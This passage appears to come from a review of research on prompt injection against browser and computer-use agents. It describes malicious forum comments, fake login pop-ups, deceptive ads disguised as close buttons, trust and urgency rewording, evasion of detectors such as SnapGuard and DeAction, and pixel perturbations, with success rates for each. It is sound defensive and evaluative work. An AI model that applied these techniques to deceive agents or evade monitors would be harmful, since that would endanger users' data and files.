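Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of comments the attacker may post, $b$ is the user's request, and $\mathcal{E}[z]$ is the starting environment with comment $z$ in place. $P_V$ is the probability distribution over the computer's final state $s$ when agent $V$ finishes, since the same agent can behave differently from run to run. The script $\mathcal{O}^{\text{adv}}$ inspects the final state and returns 1 if the attacker's goal is complete, and $\mathcal{O}^{\text{ben}}$ does the same for the user's task.

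The criterion singles out attacks that are hard to notice, because a user whose software installs correctly has little reason to look for a deleted file. It leaves out attacks that cause the same damage but also spoil the user's task, though Xiong and colleagues accept that these are still harmful.

The reported success rate is simpler than the formal objective: it is the share of cases in which at least one of up to ten attempts leaves the computer in a state where both scripts return 1. The search stops at the first success, so the rate doesn't measure how reliably the successful comment would work again.

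### Results on the 50 cases

Xiong and colleagues compared SIR with three other attacks: RedTeamCUA's fixed handwritten comment; an adapted version of MUZZLE; and StepJack, which splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps across several linked posts. The table gives joint success rates.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed handwritten comment | 16% | 4% | 0% |
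| MUZZLE, adapted | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| StepJack | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| SIR, original principles only | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| SIR, with learned principles | 54% | 24% | 28% |

SIR succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 of the 50 cases, though someone who tested only the handwritten comment would conclude that the model was safe in this setting. The comparison isn't quite even, because the handwritten comment got one attempt and SIR got up to ten. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the same comment would only reproduce the same injection. But the agent's behaviour varies between runs, as their formula allows, so a repeated comment might sometimes work.

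The comparison between the two versions of SIR is fairer because both had up to ten attempts. Learning from failures added 20, 14 and 20 percentage points on the three models. The researchers then froze the library and tested it on 50 new cases, with one attempt per case. The learned principles raised the success rate from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. This is the best evidence that SIR learns something reusable, since neither extra attempts nor feedback during the test can explain the gain.

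The range of situations is narrow, however. The original 50 cases combine different attacker goals with only two user requests, to set up a browser extension and to create a command-line shortcut. All the new cases use one request, to install a software package. In each case the user has asked the agent to follow technical advice from a forum, so the task already involves running commands that a stranger suggests. An agent comparing hotel prices might have more reason to be suspicious of such commands. Because the cases share requests, they also aren't independent, so the 95% intervals (such as 14% to 37% for Opus 4.8) probably understate the uncertainty.

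Principles learned on one model also helped against other models, but the evidence is weaker. Adding one of two principles learned on Opus 4.6 produced two or three more successes out of 50 on Opus 4.8, depending on the principle, and two or five more on Gemini. The type of goal made a larger difference. SIR got the agent to delete a file in 5 of 14 cases on Opus 4.8 and 4 of 14 on Gemini, but to send data out in only 1 of 10 cases on each model.

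When SIR succeeded, it usually needed few attempts, averaging 1.2 before the first success on Opus 4.6, 3.2 on Opus 4.8 and 2.7 on Gemini. The cost of running the agents is a greater obstacle for researchers, at about $250 for one round over the 50 cases on Opus 4.8. Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the cases in a different order, although the order could change what the library contains when each case begins.

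### Writing without knowing the user's task

SIR receives the user's request, and MUZZLE monitors the agent as it carries out the request. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *LoginTrap* whether an attacker who knows only the page can still write text that fits the user's task. The attack aims to make the agent treat logging in as a necessary step and enter the user's personal data on a fake login page.

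LoginTrap shows its generated text in a pop-up, not in a user's post. The attacker copies a real page and adds the pop-up, which also has a login button and a close button. The attacker must control the site to do this, so LoginTrap tests attacks from phishing sites. A commenter on an honest site could generate text the same way but couldn't add the pop-up.

A model first summarises the page and lists tasks a visitor might want to do there. It also writes a harmless sample task that doesn't mention logging in, to stand in for the user's real request. The model then writes several candidate texts, each giving a different reason logging in might be relevant to that page.

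Two further model calls stand in for the agent. Each receives the altered page and the sample task and predicts the agent's next action. One also gets a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. If both predict a click on the login button, LoginTrap accepts the text. Otherwise it scores the text and keeps it as a candidate for further development. It uses the scores to choose which candidates to develop, balancing those that came close to succeeding against those it has rarely tried. It can combine two candidates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one.

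GPT-4o writes and filters all the text without querying the agents under attack, which receive only the finished version. For each page, a model also writes a description for the fake login page so that the request for personal data looks consistent with the site.

Guo and colleagues copied 80 real pages and tested agents on 1,175 tasks involving them, such as finding information or comparing products. They gave each agent invented personal data along with its task. Agents using the browser-use framework with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 clicked the login button in 93% of tasks on average and entered personal data in 86%. On every page, each model disclosed data at least once in nine attempts.

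The choice of framework affected data entry more than clicking. With GPT-4o in three frameworks, agents clicked the button in 84% to 94% of tasks and entered data in 68% to 89%. Leakage was highest in Skyvern, which has a separate component to check progress. Guo and colleagues suggest that this kind of persistence helps the agent finish the form once it has accepted logging in as part of the task.

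The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the user's task for this attack. But the 86% reflects the combined effect of the text, the pop-up, the matching login page and the personal data in the agent's instructions, so it doesn't show how much the fitted text contributes. Logging in is also a routine step on many sites. A goal that fits fewer tasks, such as deleting a repository, would probably be harder to achieve without knowing what the user wanted.

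### Looking for different attacks

SIR, MUZZLE and LoginTrap all stop once an attack succeeds. One success shows that an agent is vulnerable, but other weaknesses may go untested. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) argues that a test should also count how many different kinds of attack succeed. It reports results from Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker used a single technique. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique. Training a model on the attacks such a search finds could leave it with the same weakness.

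Their system, AutoPI, works through an existing classification of injection techniques, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classification sorts injections by how the writer constructs the text, regardless of the attacker's goal or where the text appears. AutoPI's search has three phases, which a researcher can combine or leave out:

- Try a fixed injection, if there is a suitable one.
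- Write one new injection for each sub-technique, using its definition and an example.
- Rewrite the failures, keeping each one within its sub-technique.

Before writing an injection, the attacker model is given the document that will contain it, with a placeholder marking the spot. When it rewrites a failed injection, it is also given a judge model's diagnosis, for example that the agent treated the text as ordinary data, but no suggested fix. The full search allows 529 attempts per scenario: one fixed injection, 132 new ones and up to three rewrites of each new one.

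Coverage is the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques for which at least one injection succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis label every successful text after the test, regardless of which technique the attacker model was told to use. This accounts for cases where the model doesn't follow its instructions, and lets them compare AutoPI with systems that don't use the classification. The measure still favours AutoPI somewhat, because the same classification guides its search. As a partial check, they also measured how much the successful texts differed from one another, using a method that doesn't rely on the classification.

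On AgentDojo, a test set for agents that use tools such as email and banking, the full search succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Fixed text alone succeeded in 10.4%. The full search found working attacks in all six classes and with over 90% of the techniques. None of three other recent adaptive attackers succeeded with more than 65% of the techniques.

With the same amount of compute, AutoPI succeeded more often when it only rewrote the fixed injection than when it worked through the whole classification, but it used fewer techniques. The narrower search is therefore better for finding out whether an agent can fail, while the broader one is better for generating varied training examples.

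Claude Haiku 5.5 was harder to attack, and the fixed text worked in 4.1% of 97 scenarios. AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than the other adaptive attackers', and it covered 25% to 400% more classes. The systems didn't have equal numbers of attempts in these runs, because each had as many as the researchers' resources allowed.

AutoPI's results apply only indirectly to browsing agents. Some AgentDojo scenarios include web pages, but the agent gets their text through a tool and doesn't operate a browser. AutoPI also has access to the user's task, and Damianakis and Psounis say their figures favour the attacker and are not estimates of the risk in everyday use.

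### State checks and model judges

Syros and colleagues use a model to judge whether an attack worked, with an optional script that checks the website, while Xiong and colleagues use only scripts. Xiong and colleagues' adapted version of MUZZLE succeeded in 14%, 8% and 6% of cases on their three models, far below the 86.7% in Syros and colleagues' own comparison. This gap alone is not enough to conclude that the model judge inflated the earlier figure.

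Most of the gap probably has other causes. Xiong and colleagues tested much newer models, chose goals that involve the computer's files, and required the user's task to succeed. They also gave MUZZLE a single fixed comment, which disabled its search for a better place. A person checked each of the 44 successes that Syros and colleagues reported, which should have removed most false positives but wouldn't have found attacks that the judge wrongly marked as failures.

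The joint criterion explains only part of the difference. Judged by the attacker's goal alone, the adapted MUZZLE succeeded in 20%, 12% and 6% of cases. The joint criterion matters more for StepJack on Opus 4.6, where it lowers the success rate from 20% to 10%, presumably because following a trail of linked posts distracts the agent from the user's task. StepJack and MUZZLE tie on that model by the attacker's goal alone, but MUZZLE is ahead under the joint criterion. SIR falls from 60% to 54% on Opus 4.6 and from 32% to 28% on Gemini, and stays at 24% on Opus 4.8.

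How a study defines success has a larger effect. Syros and colleagues' agent on GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in 78% of runs and completed it in 33%. Measuring pursuit requires a model judge, because an abandoned attempt may leave no trace on the website. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the log of clicks and typed text, which records both stages of their attack.

None of these studies scores the same runs with both a judge and a script, so they don't show how often the judge is wrong. If MUZZLE's judge wrongly reports success and no script corrects it, the search ends with an attack that doesn't work. In SIR and AutoPI, a model only diagnoses failures, so a wrong diagnosis wastes attempts but can't make a failed attack count as a success.

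Xiong and colleagues note that a script can't determine from a computer's final state whether the agent recognised the injection or warned the user. An agent that deletes a file and reports it gets the same score as one that doesn't report it, although the user could respond to the report. In IPI Arena, the other test set that Damianakis and Psounis use, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a model judge usually decides whether it concealed this from the user. AutoPI's attack on a scenario counts as a success only if it meets every criterion.

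## Pop-ups, advertisements and dialog boxes

A pop-up covers part of a page and prompts the user to click. Agents often have to deal with harmless ones, such as cookie banners and sign-in prompts, before they can continue a task. An attacker who can display a pop-up therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent opening a particular comment. A site's owner or a compromised script can place a pop-up anywhere on a page, and an advertiser can imitate one in an ad slot.

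### The 2024 pop-up study

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that most people would recognise as suspicious. They argued that an attack on an unsupervised agent doesn't need to be hidden, because nobody is watching the screen. Their pop-up has four elements:

- The attention hook is a short phrase that makes the pop-up look relevant.
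- The instruction tells the agent where to click.
- The information banner is a label, "OK" by default, that makes the pop-up look like a button.
- The ALT descriptor describes the pop-up in the accessibility tree, for agents that receive the tree.

GPT-4o writes the hook by condensing the user's request into a few words. If the user wants to rename a browser profile, the pop-up's headline is about renaming the profile. By default, the instruction gives the pop-up's screen coordinates, or its number if the agent's software numbers the elements on the screen. The attacker therefore knows what the user asked for and exactly where the pop-up will appear.

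The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena. Some agents received only a screenshot, while others received the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered elements. Whenever the screen had room for the pop-up, the researchers added it to the agent's input without changing the page itself. Clicking the pop-up did nothing, so it could appear again at the next step.

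On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. The rate ranged from 62% for GPT-4o on the web tasks to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from screenshots on the desktop tasks. The average task completion rate fell from about 35% to 18%, a relative drop of 47%.

Measuring the share of steps in which an agent clicks a pop-up gives most weight to agents that get stuck and click the same one repeatedly. It can also understate the danger of a weak attack. In one test, an agent that was warned about pop-ups at every step clicked them in only 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks. A single click could do harm if it started a malicious download.

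### Knowing the user's request

An attacker who buys an advertisement or runs a website wouldn't normally know the user's request, so Zhang, Yu and Yang tried two other hooks. One is a fake virus alert, which doesn't depend on the task. The other is a guess at the user's request, which GPT-4o generates from the text on the screen. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked.

| Attention hook | GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, screenshot only | GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, numbered elements | GPT-4o, web, numbered elements |
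|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

Replacing the real request with a guess lowered the average from 82.4% to 32.1%, a relative drop of 61%. The headline figure of 86% therefore applies to an attacker who knows the real request, which few attackers would. But the guess came from a single prompt, and the researchers expected an attacker with access to browsing history to do better.

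The virus alert worked almost as well as the real request on the agent that saw only the screen, but much less well on agents that also received the accessibility tree, where the alert appeared as text. Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that models' safety training works better on text than on images.

The researchers consider the pop-up's exact position relatively unimportant, but their results support this only for agents with numbered elements. When the instruction was to click "here" instead of at given coordinates, the rate for the screenshot agent fell from 93.3% to 11.3%. That agent was poor at locating things on the screen, and newer agents are much better at it.

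Agents clicked on blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps, so most of the effect came from the text. Some of that text was an ALT descriptor in the accessibility tree, and leaving it empty lowered the click rate from 91.8% to 68.1% on the desktop tasks and from 62.1% to 42.9% on the web tasks. Telling the agent in its system prompt to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. A more specific warning, which also covered instructions to click, lowered the average rate from 82.4% to 61.5%. It helped the screenshot agent most, lowering its rate from 93.3% to 52.0%, and made little difference on the web tasks.

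The agents' written reasoning shows how some attacks succeeded. Agents often stopped considering how to do the task and repeated details from the pop-up, such as its coordinates. In other cases, the reasoning described the correct next step without mentioning the pop-up, but the agent still followed the pop-up's instruction on where to click. A defence that checks only the reasoning would miss these cases.

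### Advertisements for a task the attacker can't see

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to what an advertiser can normally do. The ad contains only text, images and a link, with no scripts, and the attacker does not know the user's request or which agent will visit. The researchers based the ad's layout on formats from Google's advertising service and inserted the ad into the page as a real element, so it reaches agents through every observation channel.

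The basic text doesn't mention any particular task. It says that the advertisement is blocking content the agent needs, and the link to the attacker's site is disguised as the button that closes the advertisement. The click therefore looks necessary whatever the user has asked for.

A vision-language model can then tailor the text to the site. It receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree of the site's homepage and lists ten tasks a visitor might want to do there. Given a second prompt, it rewrites the advertisement to include these tasks, because the text has to suit every visitor.

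Wang and colleagues used the same 72 VisualWebArena tasks as the 2024 study, but measured the share of tasks in which the agent clicked the advertisement. The table shows the effect of the rewriting, which they did with GPT-4o.

| Agent's model and input | Basic text | Rewritten for the site |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, tree and screenshot | 93.5% | 94.9% |
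| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accessibility tree | 37.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree and screenshot | 66.7% | 77.3% |

The rewriting helped most where the basic text was weakest, but the choice of basic text made a larger difference. In the same advertisement format, the guessed-request design from the 2024 study got clicks in 4.2% of tasks with GPT-4o and 3.2% with Claude, compared with 93.5% and 66.7% for the researchers' own text. An ordinary coffee advertisement and a blunt command to disregard the user's instructions both got no clicks. An attacker who doesn't know the user's request can therefore compensate by inventing an obstacle that would interfere with any task.

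Warnings again did little. Telling GPT-4o to avoid all advertisements left the rate at 92.6%. A warning that named the exact button lowered the rate to 56.9% when placed next to the user's request, but only to 89.4% when placed in the system prompt. A defender wouldn't normally know the button's wording in advance.

The advertisement in these tests was a pop-up covering about 8% of the screen. Shrinking it to 4% reduced its success rate against GPT-4o with numbered elements from 94.0% to 38.0%. A banner reached 77.3% and a sidebar advertisement 81.0%. UI-TARS, a small model trained specifically to operate interfaces, clicked the advertisement in only 22% to 24% of the OSWorld tasks.

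Wang and colleagues measured only the first click, after which the advertisement disappeared and the agent stayed on the same page. They argue that the rest of the attack would be easier because the attacker controls the linked page, but they didn't test this. They also used their own advertisement server. A real advertising network might refuse an advertisement with a link disguised as a close button, and the researchers acknowledge that moderation could be a significant obstacle.

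### Rejection and neglect in EVA

In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of a pop-up's appearance and its wording. They used the same text on 100 tasks and varied the pop-up's size, its position and the colour of its highlighted words. The attack success rate stayed between 13.3% and 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, and between 28.3% and 40.0% for GPT-4V. Rewriting the text raised the rate to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 61.4% for GPT-4V in the main experiment.

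This seems to conflict with AdInject's result for the smaller advertisement. But that advertisement's text shrank along with its frame, so the agent may have had trouble reading it. Lu and colleagues tested only pop-ups that were easy to see. Appearance probably matters little once an agent can read the text.

EVA therefore keeps the design fixed and has a model revise the wording. After each attempt, a program checks where the agent clicked. A click on the target button counts as a success, and a click on the close button counts as a rejection. If the agent clicked elsewhere, a language model reads the agent's reasoning to determine whether it meant to dismiss the pop-up or took no notice of it, which Lu and colleagues call neglect.

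If the agent rejects the pop-up, the attacker model makes it look more trustworthy, for example like a notice from the platform. If the agent ignores it, the model makes it seem more urgent, as something the agent must deal with before it can finish the user's task. The researchers chose these two strategies after testing five kinds of persuasion and finding that 96.6% of successful texts relied on trust or urgency.

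EVA runs this search only for practice, with access to the user's task and the agent's reasoning, which a real attacker would lack. The practice runs averaged 1.18 to 1.71 rounds of revision before succeeding. Another model turns the successful revisions into a library of rules, some general and some for particular types of site. During an actual attack, the system identifies the type of site, looks up the matching rules and writes a pop-up in a single attempt.

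Lu and colleagues tested the finished pop-ups on 252 tasks, using saved copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube pages. An attack succeeded if the agent took the action requested in the pop-up. In the table, the starting text is the pop-up before revision, and the direct version is a pop-up that a model wrote from the page without EVA's rules.

| Agent's model | Starting text | Written directly | Guessed request (2024 design) | EVA |
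|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2% | 38.8% | 26.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4% | 54.5% | 58.9% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.1% | 34.0% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.6% | 41.9% | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4V | 23.6% | 44.4% | 44.0% | 61.4% |

The rules raised the average success rate for every model, but not the rate on every site. On Gmail, EVA succeeded in 18.5% of tasks against GPT-4V, compared with 26.4% for the unrevised starting text. The rates for the guessed-request design are far above the 3% to 4% that Wang and colleagues measured, so such rates depend heavily on the agent and the test.

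Lu and colleagues suggest that models with more safety training may be easier to deceive this way, because the training teaches them to defer to messages that look official. Their evidence is weak, because they compared a handful of models that differ in many other respects and didn't measure how much safety training each had received. The only proprietary model was GPT-4V, which Zhang, Yu and Yang had already left out of their 2024 study because OpenAI was retiring it.

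### AdaptiveVPI's ordinary-looking notices

The pop-ups in these studies are somewhat recognizable by their coordinates, invented emergencies or false claims about the task. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that removes most of these signs. Its notices could belong to almost any website. The harmful part is the button's destination, which is in the page's code but not on the screen.

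The notices cover three themes, with two versions of each: proving that the visitor is human, signing in, and granting a permission or adding a browser extension. The button leads to one of three outcomes. It can start a file download, open a sign-in form on the attacker's site, or open a page there that asks for authorisation. The researchers combined the six notices and three outcomes on mock pages for ten websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, which gives

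$$10 \times 6 \times 3 = 180$$

pages for each type of agent. Each website has one harmless task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television at Walmart.

The browser-use agent receives a list of page elements with their roles and labels but not their link addresses, and the computer-use agent receives only the screenshot, so neither can tell from its normal input where the button leads. Both run on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

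### Three levels of success

Zhang and colleagues record how far each attack gets. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page, and engagement means it tries to interact with that page, for instance by clicking or typing. Compromise means the agent completes the harmful step by requesting the file, typing something into the sign-in form or sending the authorisation.

A defence can interrupt the attack at any point, so the timing has to be exact. Let $\alpha(\tau)$ be the step at which a defence first raises an alarm during a run $\tau$, or infinity if it never does. Let $u_s$ be the address of the page that the agent sees at step $s$, $a_s$ its next action, $h_{\text{land}}$ the attacker's host, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{int}}$ the set of actions that count as interaction. Then

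$$\mathrm{Div}(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists s \le \alpha(\tau): \mathrm{host}(u_s) = h_{\text{land}}\right],$$

$$\mathrm{Eng}(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists s < \alpha(\tau): \mathrm{host}(u_s) = h_{\text{land}} \wedge a_s \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{int}}\right].$$

Each expression equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Diversion still counts if it happens at the alarm step, because the agent has already arrived on the page by then. Engagement must happen before the alarm, because the defence blocks the action proposed at the alarm step. Compromise must also happen before the alarm. A download needs no second page, so it counts only towards compromise.

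A program calculates all three measures from page addresses, recorded actions and the mock sites' logs, without a model judge. The compromise measure still slightly overcounts successful attacks, because it includes any text typed into the sign-in form, even if it isn't the user's password, and any request for a file, even if the download doesn't finish.

Without a defence, the browser-use agent was compromised in 89.3% of runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. The browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one, but in 15.3% of those runs it did nothing there. If the researchers had recorded only the final outcome, they might have attributed this inaction to a defence.

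The mock pages make the attack easier because each pop-up has only one button and appears over a picture of the website, not a working copy. An agent looking for a television can do little except click the button, and a person might well do the same. The rates show that these agents don't stop when an ordinary notice interrupts them, but not how often they would choose the harmful button on a working page that also offered a way to close the notice.

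A notice worked less well when its button led to something that didn't match its message. Across all the defences, the notice offering a browser extension compromised the browser-use agent in an average of 87.3% of runs when the button started a download, but only 49.7% when it opened a sign-in form.

### The defences

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 defences with the browser-use agent and 10 with the computer-use agent. Some inspect the page for injections, some check the agent's proposed actions, and others change only the agent's instructions.

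SnapGuard, the detector in Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), *SnapGuard*, inspects screenshots without using a large model. One part measures how much visual detail the image contains. If $\nabla x_{i,j}$ is the change in brightness around the pixel at position $(i,j)$ of a screenshot $x$, the score is the variance of its size across the image:

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla x_{i,j} \rVert^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla x_{i,j} \rVert\right]\right)^2.$$

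One part of SnapGuard scores how much visual detail a page has. A page full of photographs and small text scores high, and a plain panel scores low. Du and colleagues found that pages containing injections tended to be unusually smooth, so this check flags low scores. They set the threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless images. The other part reads the words on the screen, including very faint ones, and looks for phrases that tell an agent to act or to hand over login details.

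In Du and colleagues' own tests, SnapGuard detected 66% of injections across eight kinds of attack, including 70% of the pop-ups from the 2024 study. It wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots and 4% of harmless images with embedded text.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, which checks each action before the agent takes it. An action passes if it serves the user's request rather than an instruction found on the page, causes no unauthorised harm, and could reasonably help complete the task. A language model first approves the obvious cases. For the rest, it looks for injected instructions on the screen, interprets the action and predicts its consequences before deciding. When DeAction blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can propose a different one. Ning and colleagues report that DeAction lowered attack success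 by more than 90% on RedTeamCUA, which places injections in web content that a site's users can edit.

In-context defence gives the agent a few worked examples of noticing and refusing a suspicious request. The benchmark also includes WARD, a small vision-language model trained to classify pages as malicious or harmless, and several written warnings, including WASP's. The table gives compromise rates for the original pages and for pages that an attacker model revised for each defence.

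| Defence | Browser-use, original | Browser-use, revised | Computer-use, original | Computer-use, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD (2 billion parameters) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WASP's warning | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |

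Most of the defences had already failed against the original pages, and three other detectors never raised an alarm on those pages. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction detect more obvious attacks. All three reduced compromise of the browser-use agent to zero on pop-ups from VPI-Bench, which state the malicious request openly. These defences apparently depend heavily on the injection being easy to recognise.

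SnapGuard's good results on the original pages came almost entirely from its measure of visual detail. Screenshots from the browser-use agent had uniform borders, which pushed most pages below the threshold. With the computer-use agent, SnapGuard usually flagged only the attacker's page, which was nearly empty. The agent reached that page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but never interacted with it. A legitimate sign-in page with a plain layout would probably be flagged too, although SnapGuard raised no alarms on a small set of clean pages and cookie banners.

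DeAction mainly blocked clicks on the notification and browser-extension notices, which had nothing to do with the user's task. It was less effective against notices presented as a normal step in reaching the page, such as a check that the visitor is human. It also blocked actions in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent, which would make it hard to use in practice.

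Zhang and colleagues tested a weakened DeAction, however, because they ran it on the same 8-billion-parameter model as the agent. Ning and colleagues had found that DeAction's accuracy depends on the model it runs on. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed detections and false alarms, was 82.8 with GPT-5.1 Thinking and 70.7 with an open 32-billion-parameter model. The benchmark also ends a run at the first blocked action, which prevents the agent from returning to the pop-up later but removes the feedback step that could let it recover from a false alarm.

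### Ten rounds of revision

The attacker that revises the pages knows how the defence works, including its decision rules and any prompts or examples it uses, but has no access to its code, weights or gradients. The attacker model is Qwen3-VL-8B again. In round $r$ it produces a new page

$$c_r = \mathcal{A}\left(\mathrm{desc}(\mathcal{D}),\, g,\, c_0,\, \{(c_i, y_i)\}_{i<r},\, f_{r-1}\right).$$

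Here $\mathrm{desc}(\mathcal{D})$ is a plain-language description of the defence, $g$ is the user's task and $c_0$ is the original page. Each pair $(c_i, y_i)$ contains an earlier page and how far its attack got, and $f_{r-1}$ is the defence's latest feedback. This detailed feedback might be SnapGuard's measurements or DeAction's full explanation for blocking an action. An outside attacker would normally need their own copy of the defence to obtain it.

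The attacker model can change the notice's wording and choose from a few backgrounds. It must keep the theme, the single button, the destination and the harmful outcome, and it can't add new tasks. The search stops when an attack succeeds or after ten rounds, counting the test of the original page. The researchers then run the chosen page three more times and report only those runs, so the attempts made during the search don't directly inflate the success rate.

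Across all the defences, the revised pages compromised the browser-use agent in 91.99% of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.87%. The original pages averaged about 81% and 78%. Most of the increase came from the few defences that had worked against the original pages. The compromise rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for the browser-use agent with SnapGuard, and from 36.9% to 69.8% for the computer-use agent with in-context defence.

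The changes were small. When SnapGuard flagged a page as too plain, the attacker model switched to a busier background, in one case without changing the notice. Against DeAction, it reworded the notice so that the click seemed to help with the user's task. The revised pages also succeeded roughly 4 to 7 percentage points more often with the three detectors that had raised no alarms on the originals. Part of the gain therefore came from persuading the agent rather than from avoiding detection.

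Defences still gave some protection when they directly addressed the harmful step. DeAction limited the browser-use agent's compromise rate to 43.3% when the attack required the agent to grant permission. In-context defence, which includes examples of refusing to enter login details, limited the computer-use agent's compromise rate to 46.7% on the sign-in attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two other open models on the revised pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs. With Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters), the average compromise rate was 84.1% for the browser-use agent and 92.2% for the computer-use agent. With Muse Glimmer (30 billion), the rates were 94.7% and 83.9%, respectively. The rates were usually about as high without the defences, so the results mainly show that these models also tend to click on ordinary notices.

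All three models are small, and the study includes none of the leading proprietary ones. Results for larger models are mixed. Saban's handwritten attacks, some of which used pop-ups, failed against two leading models, but LoginTrap's fake login prompt misled agents built on several proprietary models in most tasks. The login prompt resembles AdaptiveVPI's notices more than Saban's attacks do, because it also imitates a routine step.

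### A detector that flags every pop-up

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages. On the original attacks, the compromise rate fell to zero, from 87.0% for the browser-use agent and 91.5% for the computer-use agent. To measure false alarms, they replaced the notices with legitimate ones and removed the harmful destinations.

| Harmless pop-ups wrongly flagged | WARD before retraining | WARD after retraining |
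|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveVPI, browser-use agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| AdaptiveVPI, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| VPI-Bench, browser-use agent | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| VPI-Bench, computer-use agent | 0.0% | 45.6% |

The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. With the browser-use agent, it would interrupt about three in four legitimate notices like those in the benchmark. The researchers also didn't search for new attacks against it, so its perfect score applies only to fixed attacks from the benchmark that supplied its training data.

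A detector that looks only at the screen may not be able to do better, because a real session-expiry notice and a malicious copy can look identical and differ only in where the button leads. The browser has that address before the agent clicks and could compare it with the site's own, or ask the user before starting a download. The comparison would also raise some false alarms, since many honest sites send people to another company's page to sign in. None of the defences in the benchmark makes this comparison as a separate step.

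## Images and altered screenshots

An attacker can write an instruction in an image, for example across a product photograph. The agent reads the words from the screenshot much as it would read a comment, and anyone else looking at the page can read them too. An attacker can also change the colours of the pixels slightly, in a pattern that alters the numbers the model computes from the image and can make it click a particular button without any written instruction. A person sees the same photograph, perhaps with some noise.

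Written instructions take little effort to create but are easy to notice. *MIRAGE* placed readable instructions in a square about 300 pixels wide, the size of a small advertisement. Against the SeeAct framework running on four open models, a plain instruction worked in 3.7% to 16.0% of tasks, and a second standard wording worked in at most 27.0%. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, don't regard text written on a product image as a realistic attack, because shoppers would easily spot it. Software can also detect such text. SnapGuard, for instance, looks for suspicious phrases on the screen, which an attack made of pixel patterns doesn't contain.

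### Choosing the pixels

Nobody designs such a pattern by eye. The attacker picks an action, such as a click on a certain product, and calculates which small change to the image makes the model more likely to take it. In general form, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{q,c}\left[-\log P_\theta\left(a^{*}\mid q,\ S_c(x+\delta)\right)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

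Here $x$ is the original image, $q$ is a user's request and $c$ is everything else on the page. $S_c(x+\delta)$ is the screenshot of that page with the altered image in it, and $P_\theta(a^*\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, answers with the attacker's chosen action $a^*$. The quantity in brackets is about 4.6 when this probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%. The attacker averages it over many requests and pages, written $\mathbb{E}_{q,c}$, because an image fitted to one screenshot may stop working when anything around it changes.

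The constraint limits how much each colour value can change. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. A limit of $\epsilon = 16/255$ allows each value to change by up to 16, so a value of 120 can end up between 104 and 136.

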